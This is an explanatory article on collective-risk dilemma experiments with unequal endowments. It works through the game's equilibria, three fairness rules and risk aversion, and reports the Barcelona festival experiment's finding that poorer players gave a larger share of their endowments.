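# Collective-risk experiments with unequal endowments: why poorer players give a larger share

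## The game and its unequal version

In a collective-risk dilemma, group members must jointly pay a fixed sum out of their own money or face a chance, often a high one, that everyone loses what they have kept. When players start with unequal amounts, richer players usually give more money, but poorer ones give a larger share of what they have. Researchers have seen this pattern at a fair in Barcelona, among online volunteers and among students in 34 countries, although some experiments with similar rules have not produced it.

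The game belongs to experimental economics, where the amount of real money people receive depends on how selfishly or generously they choose. Manfred Milinski, an evolutionary biologist, and his colleagues introduced it in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They designed it as a small model of countries that must together cut their emissions by a certain amount or risk a disaster. Many later studies keep the climate setting, but the rules don't depend on it.

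### The original experiment

Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each player a starting sum, or endowment, of €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then saw what the others had paid. The target was €120, half of the group's starting €240, so a group would reach it exactly if everyone paid €2 every round.

If the fund held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with probability p, the loss probability, which the experimenters set at 90, 50 or 10 per cent depending on the group. Players did not get their contributions back in either case. The money from successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about the climate (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate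 change mitigation*).

Ten groups faced each loss probability. At a 90 per cent chance of losing, five of the ten reached the target. At 50 per cent only one did, and at 10 per cent none did.

The table helps explain these results. It shows the expected earnings of a player who gives €20 over the whole game and of one who gives nothing. If the group misses the target, the figure is the money the player didn't give, multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The player actually keeps either all of that money or none of it.

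| Player gives | Target met | Target missed, p = 90% | Target missed, p = 50% | Target missed, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 | €2 | €10 | €18 |
| €0 | €40 | €4 | €20 | €36 |

At a loss probability of 90 per cent, a player who pays €20 in a successful group keeps €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody in the group pays. At 10 per cent, the expected amount if nobody pays is €36, so players who care only about their average earnings should not try to reach the target. At 50 per cent, the two amounts are equal. Success rates varied with the loss probability as these incentives would suggest, but half of the groups at 90 per cent still missed the target, even though reaching it would have left every member better off than if nobody had paid.

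### Free riding and coordination

Free riding is part of the reason. In each column of the table, the player who gives nothing does twice as well as the player who gives €20. If the other five players cover the €120 by giving €24 each, the sixth keeps the full €40. Every player can work this out, and if enough of them wait for others to pay, the group fails.

Free riding is not always the selfish choice, though. Suppose p is 90 per cent and, in the last rounds, a player can see that the other five will bring the fund to €100. The player can supply the missing €20 and keep €20 for certain, or give nothing and have a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average, so the selfish choice is to contribute. Now suppose the others will give only €60. Even the player's whole €40 would bring the fund only to €100, so any contribution would be wasted and the selfish choice is to give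 nothing.

The best contribution therefore depends on what the others do. If everyone pays €20, no player gains by changing their contribution alone, and the same is true if nobody pays. Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium, and this game has many of them because players can divide the €120 in many ways. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) treat the challenge of the game as one of coordination, in which players have to settle on one of many workable divisions.

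The standard laboratory game on cooperation works differently. In a linear public goods game there is no target, and every unit that a player contributes returns a fixed benefit to each member of the group. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran both a linear game and a game with a target, and their simplest case, with two equal players, allows a direct comparison. Each player received an endowment *e* of 24 points in every round and chose a contribution *c*. In the linear game the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the product evenly, so that a player earned

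(*e* − *c*) + 0.8 × (the two contributions added together).

For each point a player gives away, both players receive 0.8 points, so the giver loses 0.2 whatever the partner does. Both players earn 38.4 points if both give everything and only 24 if both give nothing, yet in a single round a selfish player always gives nothing. Wang and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off if both defect. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, because players can reward a generous partner in the next round and withhold from a mean one.

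In a threshold public goods game the group benefits only if contributions reach a set level. Wang and colleagues set that level at 24 points for their equal pairs and paid each player a reward of 20 for reaching it, so that a player earned

(*e* − *c*) + 20 if the two contributions came to at least 24, and *e* − *c* if they did not.

If the partner gives 12 points, a player earns 32 by also giving 12 and 24 by giving nothing, so giving is now in the player's own interest. If the partner gives nothing, the player would have to give all 24 points to win the reward of 20, and would do better to keep them. Tit-for-tat is less useful in such a game because a player who gives more may lead the partner to give less.

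The collective-risk dilemma is one kind of threshold game. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, point to two features that set it apart. The outcome comes only after several rounds of contributions, so players can watch each other and adjust. And the players' own remaining money takes the place of the fixed reward. A player's expected earnings are

*e* − *c* if the group reaches the target, and (1 − p) × (*e* − *c*) if it does not.

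A player with €60 has more to lose than a player with €20, so even a selfish rich player has a reason to pay more.

All this assumes that the players know where the target lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew its location, even if they did not know how bad crossing it would be. When the location was uncertain, the game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed. A known target also makes unequal groups easier to study. Waichman and colleagues note that if the target is vague, an observer cannot tell whether a player who pays little is holding out for a different division of the burden or is just paying too little.

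Inequality complicates the coordination problem. When six players have €40 each, the obvious solution is for everyone to give €20. Wang and colleagues suggest that when endowments differ, a rich player may prefer that everyone give the same amount, while a poor player may prefer that everyone give the same proportion of their endowment. Either division would reach the target, but the group may fall short if each player follows the one they prefer.

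### How experimenters make players unequal

The simplest way to make endowments unequal is to hand out different sums at random. Vicens and colleagues did this in the Barcelona experiment, run at a fair there in December 2015. The six players in an unequal group received €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. The total of €240 and the target of €120 were the same as in the original game, and the probability of loss was 90 per cent, the highest used in that game. Because chance decided who was rich, a difference in behaviour between rich and poor players should come from their position in the game and not from the sort of people they were.

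Waichman and colleagues used a narrower spread of endowments, with three players on €48 and three on €32. They also softened the loss, giving a group that missed the target a two-in-three chance of losing three quarters of its remaining money. On average, this costs the same as an even chance of losing all of it.

Many people might think it fair to ask more of a lottery winner than of someone who worked for the money. Experiments that hand out endowments as a windfall can't show whether this matters, so Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) designed the Warwick experiment, reported in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, to find out. They ran it online with 240 people in groups of four, two of whom started with £20 and two with £10. Everyone first spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. In the "merit" groups, the two best scorers received the £20 endowments. In the "luck"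 groups, a lottery decided who received them, and players knew that their scores had no effect. In the "uncertain" groups, two players' endowments depended on their scores and the other two's on a lottery, but nobody learned which method had applied to them. Players at home could use a calculator, which the researchers accepted because they only needed players to believe that effort had earned the reward. Each group then had ten rounds to raise £30, half of its money, with a 50 per cent chance of losing the rest if it failed.

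Tavoni and colleagues created inequality within the game. In their Magdeburg experiment, all six players began with €40, but a computer made the decisions for the first three rounds. It contributed €4 a round to the fund for three players and nothing for the other three. When the players took over in round 4, the three "poor" players had €28 left, the three "rich" players still had €40, and the fund held €36. In the equal version, the computer contributed €2 a round for each player, which also put €36 in the fund and left each player with €34. The loss probability was 50 per cent throughout.

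This last method gives the poor a reason to expect the rich to catch up. A poor player in Magdeburg is poor because €12 of their money is already in the fund, while the rich players have so far paid nothing. In Barcelona, a player who draws €20 at random has just had worse luck than the others. This difference makes the Magdeburg results hard to compare directly with those from windfalls.

### Absolute and relative contributions

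A player's absolute contribution is the amount of money the player gives, and the relative contribution is that amount divided by the player's endowment. The contribution gap is the poorer player's relative contribution minus the richer player's. Suppose one player gives €14 from an endowment of €20 and another gives €28 from €60. The second player gives twice as much money, but the first gives 70 per cent of the endowment and the second about 47 per cent, so the contribution gap is roughly 23 percentage points. The €14 and €28 are close to the average amounts that the poorest and richest players gave in Barcelona.

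Absolute contributions show who filled the fund, but they are a poor measure of effort because a player with €20 could not give €28, however willing. Vicens and colleagues therefore rely mainly on relative contributions.

In the largest experiment of this family, the rich also gave more units but a smaller share of their endowments. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, had 7,504 students play in groups of four, with endowments of 120 units for two players and 80 for the other two. The rich gave 37.6 units on average (31.3 per cent of their endowments) and the poor 31.8 (39.8 per cent). Unlike in the basic dilemma, players could also buy private protection against the loss for 60 units, and rich players did so almost twice as often as poor ones. Some of the gap in shares may therefore reflect money that the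 rich spent on protecting themselves. The pattern also appears in games without a target or a risk of loss. Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled the data of 24 linear games and found that the rich contributed a smaller share there too.

In Magdeburg the relative contribution depends on what counts as the endowment, and this choice can remove a gap between rich and poor players or reverse its direction. Suppose a poor player gives €8 in the free rounds and a rich player gives €20. If the forced payments are included, each has given €20 of an original €40, so there is no gap. If only the free rounds and the money left at the start of round 4 are counted, the poor player has given 29 per cent and the rich player 50 per cent.

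### The Gini coefficient

Experimenters often describe a group's inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and moves towards 1 as one person comes to hold everything. One way to calculate it is to compare each player's holding with every player's holding, including their own, average the absolute differences, and divide by twice the mean holding.

In the 34-country experiment, for example, the four players hold 120, 120, 80 and 80 units, with a mean of 100. Comparing each player with all four, including themselves, gives 16 comparisons. Eight of them pair a rich player with a poor one and show a difference of 40; the other eight show no difference. The average difference is therefore 320 ÷ 16 = 20. Dividing this by twice the mean gives 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10, the figure that Malthouse and colleagues report for their groups at the start. The three unequal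 designs described above give fairly similar values under this calculation.

| Experiment | Money when free play begins | Origin of the inequality | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | €20, €30, €40, €40, €50, €60 | Random windfall | 0.18 |
| Warwick | £20, £20, £10, £10 | Test scores, lottery, or one of the two | 0.17 |
| Magdeburg | €40, €40, €40, €28, €28, €28 | Forced payments in rounds 1–3 | 0.09 |

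If every player gives the same proportion of their holdings, the coefficient stays the same. For example, halving the four holdings above to 60, 60, 40 and 40 leaves it at 0.10. A positive contribution gap raises it. The two players with €20 and €60 start with a coefficient of 0.25. After giving €14 and €28, they have €6 and €32 left. If their group reaches the target and they keep that money, their coefficient rises to 0.34.

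## What each player can afford to pay

Economists work out how much more a selfish rich player would pay than a selfish poor one by looking for divisions of the target in which no player can expect to keep more money by withholding their share than by paying it.

Such a division is a Nash equilibrium, which *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defined as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is the best reply to the others. The players need not have agreed on anything, and the result may be unfair or even bad for all of them.

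### When nobody wants to change their contribution

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria of the original game, in which six players have 40 units each. The argument also works when endowments differ. It assumes that players are selfish and risk-neutral (they care only about their own average earnings) and that the loss probability *p* is below 100 per cent. As before, *e* is a player's endowment and *c* is the player's total contribution. The group can end up below the target, above it or exactly on it.

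If the group misses the target, a player who has paid *c* can expect (1 − p) × (*e* − *c*). The same player could have expected more, (1 − p) × *e*, by paying nothing. The only possible equilibrium below the target is therefore the one in which nobody pays.

Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium in all the experiments described so far, because no player can reach the target alone. In Barcelona, even the richest player has only half of the €120 target. This equilibrium leaves everyone badly off. With a 90 per cent chance of loss, the six Barcelona players would keep an average of only €2 to €6 each, or €24 in total, while a group that raises exactly €120 keeps the other €120.

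If the group pays more than the target, at least one player could have paid a little less without making the group miss it. That player would have earned more, so no total above the target is an equilibrium.

That leaves groups that raise exactly the target. Here a player who pays more wastes the extra money. A player who pays less, even by the smallest permitted amount, makes the whole group miss the target, and a player who is going to do that might as well pay nothing. The choice is between keeping *e* − *c* for certain and keeping (1 − p) × *e* on average. Paying is at least as good as pulling out if

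*e* − *c* ≥ (1 − p) × *e*, or, rearranged, *c* ≤ p × *e*.

A successful group is in equilibrium if its contributions add up to exactly the target and no player pays more than p × *e*, the probability of loss times their endowment. This amount is the player's self-interest limit. For a player with €20 and a loss probability of 90 per cent, it is €18. A player who pays €18 keeps €2, which is also what they would keep on average if they paid nothing and the group failed.

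The players actually make ten decisions and can react to each other between them. Huynh and colleagues prove that this allows no other outcomes, at least for players who do not choose at random. A player who pays nothing in all ten rounds is guaranteed an average of at least (1 − p) × *e* whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can leave a player with less. A group can also reach any division that meets the condition if each player follows a fixed schedule of payments. The proof does not show that players would still want to follow their schedules after someone else had abandoned theirs.

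### Limits and margins in three experiments

The margin is the sum of all the players' limits minus the amount the group has to raise. If the margin is negative, the group can succeed only if at least one player pays more than their limit. The table gives the limits and margins for the three unequal designs. The Magdeburg figures start in round 4, when the players took over from the computer and still had €84 to raise.

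| Experiment | p | Self-interest limits | Sum of limits | Still to raise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 90% | €18, €27, €36, €36, €45, €54 | €216 | €120 | €96 |
| Warwick | 50% | £10, £10, £5, £5 | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| Magdeburg | 50% | €20 for each rich player, €14 for each poor player | €102 | €84 | €18 |

Inequality does not affect the margin in these games. Each limit is the same fraction of a player's money, so the sum of the limits depends only on the group's total money. If all six Barcelona players had €40, their limits would be €36 each and would still add up to €216. In the equal version of the Magdeburg experiment, six limits of €17 add up to €102, as in the unequal version. If unequal groups fail more often than equal ones in such a design, it cannot be because the players can afford less in total.

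The margin depends on the probability of loss. In the original experiment, where players had equal endowments, the margin was €96 at a 90 per cent chance of loss, zero at 50 per cent and minus €96 at 10 per cent. Success rates also fell as the probability of loss fell.

The Barcelona design has by far the widest margin of the three unequal designs, although its rules kept the richest players from giving as much as their limits allowed. Nobody could pay more than €4 a round, so the players with €50 and €60 could give at most €40 each, below their limits of €45 and €54. With this cap, a group could raise at most €197 without anyone exceeding their limit, which was still far more than it needed.

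In the Warwick experiment, Malthouse and colleagues chose the 50 per cent risk so that a player would have the same expected earnings whether everyone gave half or everyone gave nothing. A player with £10 can expect £5 either way. The only division that keeps all four players within their limits is therefore half from each, and even then nobody gains on average.

The permitted payments do not quite allow this division. Warwick players could give £0, £0.75 or £1.50 in each round, so neither £10 nor £5 is a possible total. Within these limits, the richer players can give at most £9.75 each and the poorer ones £4.50, which makes £28.50. Strictly speaking, selfish and risk-neutral players therefore have no equilibrium in which a Warwick group succeeds. But the group would have its £30 if the two poorer players each paid £5.25, only 25p over their limit.

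### Money that players have already paid

The Magdeburg and Warwick games have the same loss probability, and in both the full target is half of the group's original money. The margin is €18 in Magdeburg but zero in Warwick because the computer had put €36 into the Magdeburg fund before the players began to choose. Nobody could get that money back, so it no longer counted as a cost.

In any collective-risk dilemma, a player can end up paying more than their limit at the start. A player who began with *e* and has already paid *c* would pay up to *p* × (*e* − *c*) more to protect what is left, where *p* is the risk of losing it. For example, a player who starts with €40 and faces a 50 per cent risk has an initial limit of €20. If the player has paid that €20 and the group needs only a little more, the player can afford to pay up to another €10 to secure the rest.

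Every €1 paid into the fund reduces the amount still to raise by €1 but reduces the sum of the players' limits by only p × €1, so the margin between the two grows by (1 − p) × €1. In Magdeburg, €36 in the fund at a loss probability of 50 per cent adds the extra €18 to the margin. A group that starts with no margin can have a comfortable one by the last few rounds if its members keep paying.

Tavoni and colleagues similarly note that, in their game, a late payment of €4 may be worthwhile even if it takes a player's total above €20, because it can prevent earlier payments from being wasted. In their equal groups, where each player had already paid €6 and could pay only in steps of €2, they calculate that a player's total could reach €22 and still be compatible with equilibrium.

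A player who pays more than p × *e* over the whole game may not be acting generously. A selfish person would not have agreed to that total at the outset, but might still have made each payment out of self-interest at the time.

### Three ideas of a fair division

The equilibrium condition rules out some divisions of the target but usually leaves many. Players with equal endowments can narrow the choice by assuming that people in identical positions will act alike. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, describe the two equilibria that remain, one where nobody pays and one where everyone pays an equal share of the target. Vicens and colleagues point out that this approach no longer works when endowments differ.

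Players might instead settle on a division that seems fair. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, list several rules of thumb that could help two unequal players choose among the equilibria of a threshold game. Vicens and colleagues apply three such ideas to Barcelona:

- Under the equal-amount rule, everyone gives the same sum of money.
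- Under the equal-share rule, everyone gives the same proportion of their endowment.
- Under the equal-payoff rule, everyone ends the game with the same sum.

With equal endowments, all three rules lead to the same contributions. In Barcelona they lead to very different ones.

| Endowment | Self-interest limit | Equal amounts | Equal shares | Equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €18 | €20 | €10 | €0 |
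| €30 | €27 | €20 | €15 | €10 |
| €40 | €36 | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| €40 | €36 | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| €50 | €45 | €20 | €25 | €30 |
| €60 | €54 | €20 | €30 | €40 |

Each of the last three columns adds up to €120, but under the equal-amount rule the poorest player would have to contribute their whole €20, which is more than their €18 limit. That player would end up with nothing even if the group succeeded, and would be better off keeping the money and accepting a one-in-ten chance of taking it home.

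The other two rules keep every player within their limit. Equal payoffs cost the richest player €40, compared with a limit of €54. This division is hard to achieve in practice because the richest player would have to give the maximum €4 in all ten rounds, and a single lower payment would make it impossible.

In the Warwick experiment, the equal-share rule is the only one that all players can afford to follow. Contributing equal amounts would require £7.50 from each player, but the poorer players can pay at most £5. For everyone to finish with £7.50, the richer players would have to pay £12.50, but they can pay at most £10.

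If the Magdeburg players consider the whole game, the three rules give the same result, because everyone began with €40. Each rich player should give €20 in the free rounds, and each poor player should give €8.

If the Magdeburg players ignore the forced payments, the rules again give different amounts. Equal amounts would mean €14 from everyone. Equal shares of the money left in round 4 would mean about €16.50 from a rich player and €11.50 from a poor one, and equal payoffs would still mean €20 and €8. All of these payments are within the limits, but two are right at them, because a poor player who pays €14 or a rich player who pays €20 is no better off on average than if nobody pays. Tavoni and colleagues observe that the poor can gain only if they pay less than €14, and that the rich can make up the difference at no expected loss.

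In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl surveyed people who were not involved in the game and had no money at stake, and found that they had clear but conflicting views about what counts as a fair contribution.

### The limit as a share of the endowment

Rich players can afford to pay more money than poor players, but the maximum share of the endowment is the same for both. When the probability of loss is 90 per cent, every player can afford to give up to 90 per cent of what they have. Self-interest is therefore a reason for rich players to be willing to pay more money, but not for poor players to be willing to pay a larger share.

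Poorer players can give a larger share of their endowments than richer players and still act in their own interest. Suppose the six Barcelona players, from poorest to richest, give €16, €26, €34, €34, €10 and €0. The contributions add up to €120 and everyone is below their limit, so this is an equilibrium. The poorest player gives 80 per cent of the endowment and the richest gives nothing, a contribution gap of 80 percentage points. There is also an equilibrium with equal payoffs, in which the poorest player gives nothing and the richest gives two thirds, a gap of minus 67 points. The average gap between the poorest and richest players in Barcelona was about 23 points, well within the range consistent with self-interest.

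The smaller the margin between what a group can afford and what it needs, the narrower the range of possible gaps between poor and rich players' shares. In Magdeburg, the rich can together afford at most €60 of the €84 still needed, so the poor must give an average of at least €8 each, and they can afford at most €14 each. The average share that the poor give of their money left in round 4 can therefore be anywhere from 21 percentage points below that of the rich to 15 points above it. In Warwick, the average shares must be equal for a group to reach its target within the players' limits. If a Warwick group reaches its target and the poorer players give a larger share than the richer ones, the poorer players must on average have given more than half of their endowments, which is more than their starting limit.

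The percentages are equal because players are protecting their own money. In a threshold game with a fixed reward, such as the one in the 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, a selfish player can afford to pay up to the value of the reward, whether rich or poor. A reward of 20 points, for example, is two thirds of an endowment of 30 but only one third of an endowment of 60. The poorer player can therefore afford a larger share, which makes a contribution gap less surprising in this kind of game.

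### Players who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that players care only about their average payoff. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average value. A risk-averse player would pay more than p × *e* to be sure of keeping the rest. If risk aversion were stronger for small endowments than for large ones, it might explain the contribution gap.

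Whether it does depends on how a person's caution changes with the amount at stake. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion. A person of this kind makes the same choice between two options if every sum in both of them is doubled, or multiplied by any other number. The usual formula for the value that such a person places on a final sum *w* is

*w*¹⁻ʳ ÷ (1 − r),

where r measures the dislike of risk. A risk-neutral person has an r of 0, and a higher r means more caution. For values of r below 1, paying *c* to secure the target is at least as good as paying nothing and seeing the group fail if

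(*e* − *c*)¹⁻ʳ ≥ (1 − p) × *e*¹⁻ʳ.

Solving this for *c* gives a new limit:

*c* ≤ *e* × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ], where k = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

The endowment does not appear in the square brackets, so risk aversion raises the limit to the same percentage for rich and poor players. With an r of 0.5 and a loss probability of 50 per cent, for example, everyone can afford to pay 75 per cent of their endowment instead of 50. At an r of 1 or more, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad in the standard formula, so rich and poor players would pay any share short of the whole endowment.

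Huynh and colleagues use the same approach to calculate how risk-averse players would have to be to pay when the probability of loss is only 10 per cent. A player with €40 would prefer a certain €20 to a 90 per cent chance of keeping all €40 only if r, the coefficient of risk aversion, were at least about 0.85, which Huynh and colleagues regard as strong risk aversion.

In Warwick, a more moderate dislike of risk, with an r of 0.5 for all four players, raises the limits to £15 for the richer players and £7.50 for the poorer ones, and the margin from zero to £15. The group can then succeed with either a positive or a negative contribution gap. Risk aversion makes more divisions possible, but it doesn't favour those in which the poor give a larger share.

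This calculation counts only the money in the game, but participants also have money outside it. If a player with an r of 0.5 takes into account €100 that they already own, the limit at a 50 per cent risk becomes about 51 per cent of a €20 endowment and 53 per cent of a €60 endowment. This would lead richer players to accept a slightly larger share, which is the opposite of the usual finding.

Caution could explain the contribution gap only if players with small endowments were more reluctant to risk a given fraction of their money than players with large ones. In the Barcelona experiment, a random draw decided who was rich, so having less money in the game would itself have to make players more cautious.

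## The Barcelona experiment: how the burden was shared

The six players in an unequal Barcelona group could have split the €120 in many ways without anyone paying more than was in their own interest. On average, their contributions fell between equal amounts and equal shares of their endowments.

### Ten rounds at a games festival

Vicens and colleagues ran the experiment on 12 and 13 December 2015 at DAU, a festival of board and other games. 324 visitors played in 54 groups of six. In half of the groups everyone had €40, and in the other half the computer assigned the unequal endowments at random.

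The researchers used opportunistic sampling, recruiting whoever was there and willing to play. They attracted visitors by presenting the experiment as a game with its own character, Dr. Brain (Vicens, Perelló and Duch, *Citizen Social Lab*, 2018). The players were aged 11 to 73, with an average age of 32, and 42 per cent were women. Almost half were graduates, and 86 per cent were new to social experiments.

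Each player had a tablet that showed how much money all six group members started with. In each round, players had 30 seconds to choose how much to give. In half of the games they could give €0, €2 or €4, as in the original experiment, and in the other half they could also give €1 or €3. After each round, everyone saw the total in the fund, what each player had just given and how much each had left, so players could see how the group was sharing the burden and adjust what they gave in later rounds.

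Members of a successful group received their remaining money as a gift card, and the researchers promised to use the fund to plant trees in Collserola, a park in Barcelona.

When a player ran out of time, the computer made a random payment instead. Vicens and colleagues excluded four players' decisions for this reason, three in equal groups and one in an unequal group. That left 320 players, and 24 equal and 26 unequal games in which all six players' decisions were valid.

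Every group reached the target, on average after about nine rounds. Both equal and unequal groups stayed ahead of the required €12 a round for almost the whole game, and players gave less as they neared the target. In the 2008 experiment, groups fell behind, and the successful ones caught up in the last rounds.

### Contributions at each endowment

In the unequal groups, players with €20 gave an average of about €1.40 a round, those with €30 gave €2.00, those with €50 gave €2.60 and those with €60 gave €2.80. The table shows the averages for the whole game, based on the amounts Vicens and colleagues report that players took home.

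| Endowment | Average given | Share of endowment | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €14.10 | 71% | €5.90 |
| €30 | €20.10 | 67% | €9.90 |
| €40 | €21.40 | 54% | €18.60 |
| €50 | €26.30 | 53% | €23.70 |
| €60 | €28.00 | 47% | €32.00 |
| €40 (equal groups) | €21.70 | 54% | €18.30 |

The share players give drops sharply between endowments of €30 and €40, hardly changes between €40 and €50, and falls again at €60.

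Players with €40 gave almost the same amount in both kinds of group. Playing alongside richer and poorer people does not seem to have changed their average contribution.

The average unequal group contributed about €131, or 55 per cent of its money, which was €11 more than its target. If the players had divided the €131 equally, each would have paid about €22. If they had all given the same share of their endowments, the payments would have ranged from €11 for the poorest player to €33 for the richest. The average contributions of players with €20, €30, €50 and €60 all lie between the equal payment and the proportional payment for their endowment.

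These averages could arise if players aimed for a compromise between equal amounts and equal shares, or if some players wanted equal amounts and others wanted equal shares.

### "Sometimes twice as much"

Vicens and colleagues put the average share at 71.4 per cent for the poorest players and 46.6 per cent for the richest, which makes a contribution gap of about 25 percentage points. (The rounded totals of €14 and €28 give 23 points.)

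The richest players gave €28 on average and the poorest about €14, but the poorest gave a larger share of what they had. The paper's abstract states that participants with fewer resources contributed significantly more than richer ones, "sometimes twice as much". This refers to the share they gave, not the amount of money. *Cooperation and vulnerabilities in the negotiations against climate change* (2018), a summary on the lead author's website, makes the same distinction explicitly.

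In their article on the experiment's software, Vicens and colleagues add "in relative terms" to the claim. Even then, the higher average, 71.4 per cent, is only about one and a half times the lower one, 46.6 per cent. "Twice as much" may describe individual players, since someone who gave all of their €20, for example, gave about twice the average share of the players with €60.

*Wealthier people do less in the struggle against climate change* (2018), a press release from the Universitat Rovira i Virgili, repeats the claim without saying that it applies in relative terms. It also includes the €50 players among those who gave less than a fair share, which the researchers define as half of the endowment, but these players gave slightly more than half on average.

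### Sorting the players by behaviour

Players with the same endowment did not all behave alike. Vicens and colleagues first looked for players who followed one of three simple strategies until their group reached the target. Only 42 of the 320 did. Thirty gave exactly half of their endowment, 11 gave as much as the rules allowed, and one gave nothing.

To find less obvious patterns, the researchers used clustering, in which a computer groups people by how similarly they behave, without predefined categories.

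The researchers first put payments on a common scale by dividing each one by a tenth of the player's endowment. A player with €20 who pays €1 scores 0.5, and so does a player with €60 who pays €3. Someone who scores 0.5 in all ten rounds gives half of their endowment.

Some groups reached the target in the sixth round and others only in the tenth, so comparing players round by round would have been misleading. The researchers instead divided the game into six stages according to how much money was in the fund. The first five stages each covered €24 of the climb to €120, and the sixth covered any rounds after that. They averaged each player's scores within each stage. In one of their examples, a player with €40 pays €4 and then €3 while the fund holds less than €24. The average payment is €3.50, so the player's score for that stage is 0.875.

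Each player now had a row of up to six scores, and the computer measured how far apart the rows were. It then grouped the players using Ward's method, which starts with each player as a separate cluster. At each step, the method merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared differences between the players and the average of their cluster.

The clustering would eventually put every player into one cluster if it were not stopped. To decide where to stop, the researchers calculated 26 indices, each of which gives a suggested number of clusters, and used the number given by the majority. They also repeated the clustering on 1,000 random samples of the data to check whether the same players were still grouped together. On a scale where 1 means they always were, the clusters averaged 0.75 in the equal groups and 0.83 in the unequal ones.

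This produced two clusters in the equal groups and three in the unequal groups. The table shows each cluster's average scores at three of the six stages.

| Groups | Cluster | Players | Fund at €0–24 | Fund at €49–72 | Fund at €97–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Generous | 97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Equal | Greedy | 62 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Unequal | Hyper-generous | 12 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
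| Unequal | Generous | 70 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unequal | Greedy | 79 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The generous and greedy clusters look much the same in both kinds of group. The unequal groups also had 12 "hyper-generous" players, all of whom had started with €20 or €30. They contributed so much per round in the middle of the game that they would have run out of money if they had done so for ten rounds.

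For most endowment levels, Vicens and colleagues report the percentage of players who belonged to the two more generous clusters. These percentages and the cluster sizes give the following numbers for the unequal groups.

| Endowment | Players | In a generous or hyper-generous cluster |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| €30 | 27 | 17 (63%) |
| €40 | 54 | 27 (50%) |
| €50 | 27 | 14 (52%) |
| €60 | 27 | 5 (19%) |

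Most of the poorest players were in a generous cluster and most of the richest were in the greedy one, but there were exceptions at both ends. Seven of the 26 players with €20 counted as greedy.

"Greedy" is a harsh name for the third cluster. Its members began by contributing at a rate that would have used up slightly more than half of their endowments, then contributed less as the fund grew. At a score of 0.55, a player with €60 contributes €3.30 a round, which is more than the €1.64 from a "generous" player with €20 and a score of 0.82.

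Players with small endowments could also reach higher scores, because nobody could pay more than €4 a round. A player with €60 could not score above 0.67, which is lower than the generous cluster's average at every stage before the target. The clusters therefore partly reflect the €4 limit.

### Inequality at the end of the game

Players in equal and unequal groups took home almost the same amount on average, about €18, but earnings were far less even in the unequal groups. Vicens and colleagues calculate that the Gini coefficient in these groups rose from 0.18 at the start to 0.35 at the end.

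The larger shares given by poorer players account for only about half of this increase. If every player had given the average for their endowment, the coefficient would have risen to about 0.26. The rest comes from large differences in giving between players who started with the same amount.

Such differences explain all of the inequality in the equal groups, where every player began with €40. The coefficient in these groups rose from 0 to 0.18 by the end of the game, which is about where the other groups started.

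### What players thought was fair

After the game, the players answered 15 questions about their decisions and about climate change. Vicens and colleagues report that 66 per cent agreed that contributions should be proportional to endowments. In the unequal groups, however, people who firmly supported this idea gave less than those who did not.

This comparison is hard to interpret when it includes players with different endowments. If poorer players were more likely to agree, those who agreed would have given less money on average simply because they had less to give.

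Comparing only the players with €60 avoids this problem. Those who supported proportional giving paid an average of €2.60 a round, or 43 per cent of their endowment over the game. The others paid €3.05 a round, or 51 per cent. The supporters therefore fell further short of an equal share than the others did.

The richest players who supported proportional contributions may have been sincere. In the questionnaire that Vicens and colleagues reproduce, the statement they supported also explained that people who started with more should contribute more and those who started with less should contribute less. A player who gave €26 out of €60 could honestly agree with that, having given far more money than the players who started with €20. The players answered after the game, which may have influenced their views. The sample is also small, as the averages imply that about 15 of the 27 richest players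 were supporters.

About 87 per cent of participants said that their contributions should not depend on what others gave. Vicens and colleagues consider this inconsistent with how the players behaved, because players took the money in the fund into account when deciding what to pay. But a player can give less as the target approaches without copying anyone else. In an earlier version of the paper, they treated the same answers as consistent with the players' behaviour.

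The questionnaire also tested knowledge of climate change, and 91 per cent of participants failed. At least one question went beyond the basics, asking for the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of what climate change could cost in 2050. Vicens and colleagues conclude that such knowledge played no relevant part in how much people gave, but so few people passed that the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

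### Vulnerable poor players and selfish rich ones

Because players' positions were drawn at random, the experiment gives good evidence that position affected the share they gave, but weaker evidence about why.

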